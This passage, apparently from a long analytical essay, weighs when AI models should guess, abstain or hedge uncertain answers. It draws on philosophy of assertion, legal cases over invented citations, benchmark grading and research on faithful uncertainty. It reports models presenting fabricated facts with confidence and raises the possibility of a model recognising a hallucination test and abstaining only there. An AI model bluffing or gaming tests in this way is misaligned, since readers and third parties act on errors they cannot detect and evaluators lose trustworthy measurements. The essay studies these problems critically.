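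Early diagnosis is also urgent, but the simple formula fails there because some errors do far more harm than others. Doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis start antibiotics before the laboratory confirms it, even if a viral infection is more likely, because untreated bacterial meningitis can kill. A model that named only the most likely disease would point them to the wrong treatment. They also need the less likely diagnosis and a rough probability for it.

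The American philosopher William James made a philosophical case for taking such risks in *The Will To Believe* (1897). He was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James objected that people who seek knowledge have two separate duties, "Believe truth! Shun error", because a person who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. Clifford's rule treats error as worse than missing a truth, a preference James attributed to fear of being duped rather than to reason. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a wound. In terms of a scoring rule, Clifford sets the error penalty so high that answering is rarely worthwhile, and James replies that logic alone doesn't determine the penalty.

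James's argument, however, covers only what he called forced options, where declining to choose has the same effect as choosing one side. His main example was religious faith. He recommended waiting for the evidence when no choice is forced, which he thought was almost always the case in science and usually the case in everyday life. Law courts were an exception, since a judge has to decide on the best evidence available then. His argument therefore supports guessing by forecasters, and perhaps by doctors, but gives little support for a chatbot inventing someone's birthday when the user is merely curious.

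### Choosing how specific to be

A model that doesn't know a date can still choose between naming a day, a month or a season. In Dorst and Mandelkern's theory, this choice is a trade-off between accuracy, the chance that the guess is true, and informativity, the share of possible answers that it rules out. In *Better Guesses* (2025), Linnemann and Azhar propose a simpler formal account that keeps the same trade-off but calls informativity "specificity".

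The main example in *Good Guesses* is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Based on the choices of past applicants with the same offers, he has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, although it is probably false. "Yale or Harvard" is natural too. But "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds absurd, even though it is slightly more likely to be true (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%). A sensible guess never includes one option while leaving out a more likely one.

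To explain this, Dorst and Mandelkern give a false guess a value of 0 and a true one a value of J^Q. Q is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being specific. A guess with probability P is then worth on average

P × J^Q

"Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its Q is 0.75. Naming all four schools amounts to declining to guess. It rules out nothing, so its Q is 0 and it is worth 1, whatever J is. The table shows the results for three values of J.

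| Guess | Chance of being true | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As J rises, the best guess becomes more specific. "Yale" is the best guess only when J exceeds 10.25. The formula also implicitly penalizes error, because a false guess scores 0 and declining to guess scores 1. A guess therefore beats silence only if its chance of being true exceeds 1/J^Q, which is about 17% for "Yale" at J = 10.25.

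The same formula shows how "in autumn" can beat both an exact date and silence. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of naming the day an event happened and an 80% chance of being right that it was between September and November. The exact date rules out 364 of 365 days, and "in autumn" rules out 274. "In autumn" beats silence once J exceeds about 1.35. The exact date beats "in autumn" only when J exceeds about 76,000, which means valuing a complete answer tens of thousands of times more than a true answer that rules nothing out. A model with only a vague memory of the date should therefore nearly always give the season.

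However, the formula counts the days that an answer rules out but doesn't account for why the asker wants the answer. "In autumn" saves a historian three quarters of the work of searching a year of newspapers, but is no use to someone who wants to send a birthday card on the right day. Dorst and Mandelkern distinguish a person's best guess from what it is prudent to say aloud, and note that threats and rewards can change what is prudent to say without changing the best guess. Their theory helps a model choose among guesses, but the asker's V and H still determine whether the model should offer one.

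People do seem to guess roughly in this way. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants looked at a box of balls in four colours and guessed the colour of one drawn at random. They could name as many colours as they liked. When the box held three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four colours. When it held nine of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the most common colour. When it held six, three, two and one, about half named one colour and about half named two.

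Dorst and Mandelkern's theory fitted these choices fairly well, but it failed on a box with four colours in the numbers five, three, three and one. It predicted that most people would name two colours, but most named either one or three. Quillien and two colleagues had predicted this result from their own theory, in which a guess roughly conveys the probabilities. Saying "red or blue" suggests that blue is more likely than yellow, so people avoid saying it when the two are equally likely. If listeners interpret guesses in the same way, they will take a single date from a chatbot to be more likely than any other. That would mislead them if the model would give a different date when asked again.

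### What developers have said in defence of guessing

The best-known defence of guessing came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a 2023 conference held by the software company Salesforce. He told Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, that much of the value of these systems was closely related to the fact that they hallucinate, according to the edited transcript in Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Altman said developers could build a model that never said anything it wasn't completely sure of, but "it won't have the magic that people like so much". Benioff took the opposite view. A few hours earlier he had said of hallucinations, "I call them lies", according to ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023*.

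Altman was defending the value of new ideas, not wrong answers about someone's birthday, and he remarked that databases already serve people who just want to look something up. The rule he rejected, that a model should answer only when it is completely certain, is also extreme. It corresponds to an infinite penalty for errors, whereas under a penalty of 1 an answer only has to be more likely right than wrong.

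The argument for guessing is stronger for creative work than for factual questions. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will ...*, quotes Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, whose software helps marketing firms write pitches. Orlick calls hallucinations "an added bonus" because customers get ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. A marketer can judge an idea by reading it, and a bad one wastes only the time spent reading. H and c are therefore both close to zero, so even a very low success rate is acceptable. In the same article, Altman told an audience in India in June 2023 that models would have to learn when users want creativity and when they want accuracy, and he expected hallucination to be a much smaller problem within two years. Nearly three years later, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*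 (2026) reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less but were still giving inaccurate answers in very confident language.

OpenAI's current position is more conditional than Altman's remarks. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models that when a request is unclear they should typically "take a stab" at it, unless a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. For example, a user who asks about colleges in Rochester should get a list for Rochester, New York, with an offer to cover a different Rochester instead. If a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name, rather than say that the pill looks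 like ibuprofen. These examples differ in much the same way as the film and the dose. A user in Minnesota will notice at once that the colleges are in the wrong state, but a user given the wrong name for a pill may swallow it.

For questions beyond a model's knowledge, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking alone is not enough to decide whether a model should guess. The decision also depends on how much better a right answer is than no answer, how much worse a wrong answer is, and how likely each is, none of which the ranking includes.

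Another argument is purely commercial. In September 2025 Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. Xing said that "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," according to a news story in *Science* reposted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

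The evidence for this is thin. The 30% is Xing's own extrapolation, not a rate measured in ordinary use. GPT-5-thinking-mini did abstain on about half of SimpleQA, but most people's everyday queries are easier than the questions on that test. Xing's evidence that users would leave is an anecdote from an air-quality project, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that looked confident. A reading on a public display is very different from an answer to a question someone chose to ask, so experiments on what chatbot users prefer are better evidence.

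Even if Xing is right about users, the argument explains why a company might want its model to guess, but doesn't show whether guessing is good for the people who ask. The company loses revenue when a user leaves, while the user suffers most of the harm from acting on a wrong answer. People could well prefer a chatbot whose unmarked guesses do them more harm than good, especially if they seldom find out which answers were wrong.

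### When the asker takes the guess for knowledge

The V, H and c model assumes that the asker knows the answer is a guess. Suppose that the asker gains 10 units from a right answer, loses 10 from acting on a wrong one and loses 2 by checking, and that the model's guess has a 30% chance of being right. An asker who knows this will check, and gains 1 unit on average. An asker who believes that the answer is 95% certain has no reason to check, and loses 4 on average. Silence would have left both at 0, so the guess helps only the asker who knows how uncertain it is.

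Most users can't tell from the wording which answers are guesses, so they have to choose one policy for all answers. On a hundred questions with these same values, a model might know 80 of the answers and guess at the other 20. If 30% of its guesses are right, it gets 6 of those 20 right and 14 wrong.

| What the model does with the 20 | What the user does | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, without marking the guesses | Checks every answer | 660 |
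| Guesses, without marking the guesses | Acts on every answer | 720 |
| Stays silent | Acts on every answer | 800 |
| Guesses, and the user can tell which answers are guesses | Checks only the guesses | 820 |

Guessing is the best policy in the table if the user can tell which answers are guesses, and otherwise it is worse than silence. Its advantage in the bottom row is small and depends on the guesses being reasonably good. If only one in ten were right, as with GPT-5-mini's extra answers on SimpleQA, the burden of checking them would outweigh the benefit, and silence would again be better.

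The difficulty remains as models improve. With these values, checking everything is worthwhile only when more than 20% of the answers are wrong. If the model knew 60 of the answers and guessed at the other 40 with the same success, 28 answers would be wrong, and a sensible user would check them all and act on no errors. With 14 wrong, the same user stops checking and acts on all 14. The user is better off overall, but every remaining error does its full harm. Axios also worries that people might stop checking once AI is right often enough. The linguist Emily Bender, whom O'Brien interviewed, expects the remaining errors to be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. If so, even users who still check would miss more of them.

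A general warning doesn't solve this either. ChatGPT displays a notice asking users to check important facts, but OpenAI points out that the notice doesn't depend on what the model says in a given answer. A user who took it literally would check every answer, which gives the worst result in the table.

Defenders of guessing can reply that the question often makes the uncertainty obvious. Dorst and Mandelkern observe that people make flat predictions all the time, such as "He'll end up at Yale", and that nobody finds this strange. The listener knows that the speaker can't be sure, because he hasn't chosen yet. A user who describes half a film plot, or who asks outright for a guess, also knows that the answer may be wrong. These users have accepted the risk, and James was defending people in their position when he claimed the right to choose "my own form of risk".

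The reply doesn't apply to questions that normally have a known answer. A person who answers "When is her birthday?" with an exact date usually knows it. Somebody who asks what PGGB stands for has no reason to suspect that the expansion is invented, so they haven't chosen to take a risk.

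## The case for silence over an unmarked error

The case for silence rests on the habit of normally stating as fact only what one knows. Because people have that habit, a user who reads an invented expansion of the acronym PGGB has good reason to believe it. Readers can't tell a model's fluent guess from its knowledge, so they treat both as vouched for. Each unmarked error therefore makes the model's right answers less useful too, and the harm often falls on people who never asked the question.

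### What a flat statement promises

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice tried to explain how listeners understand more than a speaker literally says. He proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quality is to try to say what is true, and it includes the rule "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the conversation requires.

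One of Grice's examples shows the two maxims in conflict. Someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives, and a companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is too vague to plan a route by, so the listener assumes that the companion doesn't know the town and won't name one without evidence. If the companion had said "Nîmes", the listener would have concluded that he knew the town. A reader who gets an exact date from a chatbot draws the same kind of conclusion, whether or not the model had any grounds for it.

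Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defends a stricter rule, the knowledge norm of assertion, which says that people should assert only what they know. In one of his arguments, a friend tells a lottery ticket-holder flatly, before the result is announced, that the ticket didn't win. The ticket-holder later learns that the friend was relying only on the long odds. The ticket-holder can fairly complain, although the statement was almost certain to be true, because it sounded like inside information. The rule also explains why it is absurd to say "Her birthday is 12 March, but I don't know when her birthday is". Both halves could be true, but the second denies the knowledge that the first implies.

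A common objection to the norm is that a speaker can break it through bad luck. Suppose a doctor relies on a laboratory report that a clerk has mislabelled and tells a patient the wrong blood group. The doctor didn't know the blood group and so broke Williamson's rule, yet few people would say that the doctor spoke improperly. Critics such as Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey conclude that a speaker needs good grounds rather than knowledge. Williamson replies that the doctor broke the rule but has a good excuse. The dispute matters for a model that repeats a mistake found in every reference book, but not for one that states a birthday with a one-in-ten chance of being right, since that breaks both rules.

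If readers take a chatbot's flat statements as they would take a person's, an unsupported one misleads them, whatever goes on inside the model. The argument for silence therefore doesn't depend on whether a program can vouch for what it states. That is debatable, since Grice and Williamson were writing about people, whom others can hold to their word.

### How errors devalue right answers

Suppose that a model gives every answer in the same assured tone, and that its guesses are right one time in ten. A reader who can't pick out the guesses has to trust every answer equally. If the model knows K answers and guesses at another G, the share of its answers that are right is

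(K + 0.1G)/(K + G)

If a model gives one unmarked guess, with a 10% chance of being right, for every eight reliable answers, an average of 8.1 out of 9 answers will be correct, or 90%. Anyone who needs to be more than 90% sure before acting has to check all nine, including the eight reliable ones. For someone who needs to be more than 99% sure, one such guess for every 89 reliable answers has the same effect.

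Real readers can reasonably trust an answer about the capital of France more than one about an obscure person's birthday, so the loss is mainly on obscure questions, where people most need help.

### People who never chose the risk

William James defended a person's right to choose their own risk, but many of the documented harms from AI fabrications have fallen on people who made no such choice. Courts keep an unusually good record of these harms. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve citations of cases that don't exist. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

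The number of cases fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may be due to the time it takes to find cases. These figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total at the end of December 2025 as 712. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 of the older cases later, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

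Of the 50 latest decisions in the database in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves, 18 concerned lawyers and a few concerned officials. In *Payne v. State*, a criminal case in Georgia, Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as having relied on invented case law. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had cited authorities that don't exist, leaving both sides without a result. According to Bloomberg Government, judges elsewhere complain that invented citations distract from the merits of the cases before them.

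Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". But the database leaves out every false citation that no court noticed or mentioned, so the true number is higher. More importantly, these errors were easy to catch. The users didn't check the citations, although looking one up takes minutes and lawyers have a professional duty to do it. The case for guessing relies on users checking whenever it is easy to do so.

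Science has a similar problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 citations of works that don't exist. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. The invented references also disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars, so other researchers lose recognition through errors they had no part in.

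Taxpayers can bear the cost too. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report on the welfare system. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department said the recommendations still stood, so the main harm was lost confidence in a document the public had paid for. In June 2026 KPMG had similar trouble with a report on AI, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of ...* (Hale, 2026).

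### Two rulings on who should have checked

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers in November 2022, after their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A link in the same reply led to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

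Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before the release of ChatGPT, so the error may not have come from a language model. The ruling is better evidence on who is responsible for a chatbot's unqualified statements than on how often language models invent things.

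A court in the US state of Georgia was much less sympathetic to the claimant in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

The law professor Eric Goldman explains the court's reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the claim without trying to verify it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

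General warnings therefore counted in OpenAI's favour, although they don't help a user tell a wrong answer from a right one. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the foundation filed it. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Without those more specific signs, the general warnings might have carried less weight.

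Goldman remarks that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is no point in bringing them. That would leave a gap, because the warnings went to Riehl and the falsehood was about Walters. A warning helps the person who reads it, but it doesn't protect the person a false statement describes if a less careful reader believes the statement.

The court also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a model it knew would make mistakes. It reasoned that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however careful the developer had been. The ruling therefore leaves room for claims against careless developers, but it doesn't support a duty to stay silent whenever an answer might be wrong.

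### The charge against the benchmarks

Developers keep releasing models that make unmarked errors despite the harm these errors do. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests the field uses to measure progress. They describe an "epidemic" of penalising uncertainty, which keeps models guessing as if they were always taking an exam.

The mathematical core of the charge is a short proof that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading. Suppose a question has n plausible answers, not counting abstentions, and the grader accepts at least one of them. Let pᵢ be the chance, as far as the model can tell, that the grader accepts answer i. Since at least one answer is acceptable, the chances add up to at least 1:

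p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1

If the probabilities of n possible answers add up to 1, the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/n. Giving that answer has an expected score of at least 1/n points, and abstaining earns 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score.

The proof holds for any model, with or without a search tool, but the advantage of guessing may be tiny. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, a guess gains 1/365 of a point on average. The proof also assumes that the grader accepts some answer other than an abstention, which isn't true of every test. Kalai and colleagues mention a social bias benchmark in which the model is told that a Christian and a Muslim were running from a bombing and is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "I don't know", which earns full marks.

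The 2025 preprint reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. Nine were binary and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which is also the only one of the ten benchmarks in the 2026 article that offers any credit.

| Benchmark | What earns the points | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
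| BBH | Choosing the right option or matching the exact answer | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Giving an answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or giving an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about the form of a text | None |
| SWE-bench | Writing a software fix that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating out of 10 from another language model | Partial |

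Even WildBench may favour bluffing. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know". They assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other tests also use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which slightly increases the average score for bluffing.

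The count of nine in ten overstates how many of these benchmarks reward made-up facts. Most of the ten measure reasoning or skill more than memory for obscure facts. IFEval asks for things like a summary of more than 300 words without commas, where "I don't know" would make little sense. A programmer can detect a failed software fix on SWE-bench by running the tests. The review also describes the leaderboards of June 2025, and practice has begun to shift. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that deducts a point for each error.

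### Why one more test would not be enough

Researchers have already built many tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these can't offset the main benchmarks, because a model loses points for abstaining on every binary test. They contrast this with the habit of beginning too many replies with "Certainly". A single test could fix that habit, because a model can drop the word without lowering its scores on other tests.

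Simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a developer averages ten tests, nine of them binary and one with an error penalty of L, and the model behaves the same way on all of them. A guess with a chance p of being right gains p points on each binary test and p − L(1 − p) on the other. The total is 10p − L(1 − p), which is above zero when

p > L/(10 + L)

If the tenth test deducts one point per error (L = 1), guessing raises the model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds about 9%. If the tenth test were the only one, the threshold would be 50%. The tenth test would have to deduct 10 points per error to bring the threshold back to 50%.

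This assumes that the developer gives every test equal weight. A developer who cared a lot about errors could count the hallucination test more heavily or refuse to release a model that failed it. But the preprint quotes the *2025 AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, as saying that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". A model might also learn to recognise the hallucination test and abstain only there, so that it scored well on every test without being more careful with users.

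### Does grading keep models guessing?

The proof shows that binary grading rewards guessing, but models might keep guessing for other reasons. Pretraining produces fluent errors before benchmarks have any influence, and later training may not remove them all. People who rate answers during training may also prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance. In a 2025 talk, Vempala described the research as "entirely theoretical".

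The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues adds a test of a simple way to reduce errors. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they didn't, the final reply became "I don't know". The table gives the results per hundred questions, with the error rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
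|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, while one who deducted a point for each error would adopt it. This is good evidence that the incentive exists on a real test with leading models, but it doesn't show whether any company has rejected such a method to protect its scores.

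OpenAI's conduct counts against a strong version of the claim. The company released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, at a time when nearly all the main benchmarks were binary. Leaderboards may give developers a reason to favour guessing, but they evidently don't force them to. Three of the four people behind the theory work or have worked at OpenAI, and their explanation places much of the blame on tests that the whole field shares, although each company decides what to train its models for and when to release them.

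The influence of human preference is hard to separate from that of benchmarks. WildBench rates replies to real users' requests largely by how helpful they are, and a person rating answers during training could easily mark down an honest "I don't know" as unhelpful. But the preprint cites evidence that training on human feedback has reduced some kinds of error, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

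The blogger Russ Abbott makes a more basic criticism, that OpenAI's explanation of hallucination rests on a confusion between producing fluent language and producing valid statements. This seems mistaken as an objection to the theory of pretraining, which explicitly separates valid statements from plausible errors. OpenAI also points out that a model in pretraining sees fluent text without any labels for true and false. But the criticism raises a difficulty for the claim that hallucination persists because of grading. If pretraining never aimed at truth, we should expect fluent falsehood until something corrects it, and weak correction might be enough to explain why it persists.

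Binary grading is thus a plausible reason why models still guess, and probably one of several. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model with graders that differ only in how they treat abstentions. That could show how strongly grading affects a model's behaviour, though not how much leaderboards influence companies' decisions.

### What silence withholds

A model that never answers makes no errors, so no lawyer can copy an invented case from it, but it is also useless. The norms of assertion don't rule out such a model. Williamson's rule sets a condition for speaking but doesn't require anyone to speak. Among Grice's maxims, the demand for enough information counts against constant silence, but the case for silence has so far relied only on the demand for evidence.

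Its defenders therefore have to say how many right answers they would give up to prevent an error. In the experiment with repeated answers, Gemini 3 Pro lost about ten right answers per hundred questions and avoided 19 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. The check would make the model less useful to the user looking for a film title, who loses only a fifth as much from a wrong title as they gain from the right one. It would clearly be worth having for the parent asking about a dose of medicine.

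An unnecessary "I don't know" can also mislead. A user who gets that reply will assume the model has no useful answer, even if its best answer had an 80% chance of being right. Staying silent at the right moments is easiest for a model that knows nothing about a subject. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can decline every question in the language. A model that knows some Māori has to work out how sure it is of each answer.

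Most of the argument doesn't apply when the model says it is guessing. "I'd guess 12 March, but I don't know" doesn't offer the date as knowledge, so it breaks neither Grice's rule nor Williamson's. The reader knows to check the date and can go on trusting the model's unhedged statements. People who get the guess secondhand are less well protected, because a lawyer who copies a citation into a brief can easily leave out the words "I'd guess".

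## The case for answering and marking the guess

A marked guess gives the reader the same date as an unmarked one, without implying that the model knows it. Yona and colleagues base their position on this difference. Take again a model that is right on 60 of a hundred obscure questions. If it declined to answer, readers would lose the 60 right answers. If it stated every answer flatly, they would get those 60 along with 40 confident errors. If it marks every answer as uncertain, readers still get the 60 right answers, and the 40 errors no longer count as hallucinations in the narrower sense.

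Those 40 answers are still wrong under the new definition. Marking an error reduces its harm only if readers learn something from the mark and act on it. Yona and colleagues compare a good model to a good doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses rather than for knowing everything. A doctor who called every diagnosis a hypothesis would be no help, so the proposal needs a standard for when to hedge and how strongly.

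### Ten answers to one question

Yona and colleagues call their standard, a match between an answer's wording and the model's consistency, faithful uncertainty. To measure consistency, researchers put the same question to the model many times and count how many of the replies contradict the answer:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting replies)/(all replies)

They then use another language model to estimate the claim's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. The claim's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between its decisiveness and the answering model's confidence in it.

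Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1847 six times, 1851 three times and 1874 once. Four of the ten answers contradict 1847, so the model's confidence in that year is 0.6. The table compares five possible replies, with invented but plausible figures for decisiveness.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1847." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
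| "I think it opened in 1847, but I'm not certain." | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "This is a wild guess, but perhaps 1847." | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "It opened in the middle of the nineteenth century." | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "It's a long shot, but possibly 1851." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Too much doubt lowers the score as much as too little. The vaguer fourth reply scores well without any hedge, because only the answer 1874 contradicts it. The last reply gets full marks although it isn't the model's best guess, so a developer who wants the best guess has to reward it separately.

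A reply with several claims gets the average of their scores. Suppose the model also says, ten times out of ten, that the bridge is made of iron. Stating both claims flatly scores 0.8. A general warning that lowers the decisiveness of both to 0.6 also scores 0.8, because it needlessly casts doubt on the claim about iron. To score 1, the reply must hedge the date but not the material.

### How this differs from calibration

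None of these scores depends on when the bridge really opened. Calibration compares stated confidence with the facts over many answers, while faithfulness compares the wording of one answer with the model's own repeated answers.

A model can therefore be calibrated without being faithful, and vice versa. A model that gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if it would repeat half of its answers every time and the other half one time in five, its faithfulness is only 0.6. A model that marks an answer "60% sure" whenever six replies in ten agree with it is faithful, even if only three in ten of those answers are right.

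Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty, in which a model reports how consistent its own answers are, is more achievable than separating truth from error, which requires information about the world that the model may not have. However, consistency depends on how the model generates text. If developers make a model choose its most probable next word every time, it will repeat nearly the same answer however unsure it is. A confidence of 0.6 therefore describes a model at a particular level of randomness.

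### How well models match their words to their confidence

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of ten question sets. They compared each answer with 20 further answers from the same model. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the answers agreed and how decisive each claim sounded. Its decisiveness ratings correlated moderately well with human ratings, at about 0.67.

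The main score averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model can't score well just because the questions are easy. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often expressed no doubt, even when their repeated answers disagreed. With the best of four simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording made little difference.

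Liu and colleagues then developed MetaFaith, a method that requires no retraining. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions that described an assistant highly sensitive to its own confidence and gave examples of hedging language. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, including results for instructions without the description of self-awareness.

| Model | Simple instruction | Without the self-awareness description | Full MetaFaith instruction |
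|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The shorter version, which didn't ask the model to reflect on itself, produced at least half of the improvement in every model. The full instruction largely preserved accuracy, and human judges preferred its answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

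Two methods that aim to align a model's confidence with its accuracy lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Developers therefore can't assume that improving calibration will also make a model's wording more faithful.

These models are now old, but a more recent measurement suggests that unprompted hedging is still a poor guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compares hedges with correctness rather than consistency. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Given the paper's error rates, about 17 of every hundred answers were hedged, and 11 of those were wrong. About 33 of the other 83 were also wrong, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the errors.

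Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, may help more than instructions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) credits Eikema and colleagues with improving models' hedges in this way. But Yona and colleagues point out that a model learns false doubt if a training example teaches it to express doubt about a fact it knows. What a model knows changes during training, so the examples have to change too. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, without detecting its own uncertainty.

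### Objections from Yona and colleagues' own discussion

Yona and colleagues discuss three objections to their proposal. One is that work on hedging could divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They answer that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge, and that users will still ask even a very knowledgeable model questions at the edge of its knowledge. This seems right, since the two goals don't conflict.

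Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers, which may be partly why training makes models sound so sure. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal applies to factual questions, not creative work, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without cluttering the rest of its reply. That would make hedges less irritating, but experiments are needed to find out whether readers want or heed them.

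The third objection comes from researchers who think that models already represent internally which statements are true, and that better tools could read this out. A model that could separate its right answers from its wrong ones would have much less need to hedge. Yona and colleagues support the search for such a signal but doubt that one exists for every rare fact. They also note that signals of a model's confidence are available now. If the search succeeds, it could also make hedges more accurate.

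### If every answer carries a hedge

A more immediate worry is that models will hedge everything. But a model that hedges an answer it would give ten times out of ten violates faithful uncertainty, just as an overconfident model does.

The main score in *MetaFaith* enforces this rule less strictly than it seems to. If a model hedged every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5, and its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two would be 0.25 and the model would score 0.75. That equals the best result in the table above, although the hedges would carry no information. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, which is true of a model that always sounds certain but not of this one.

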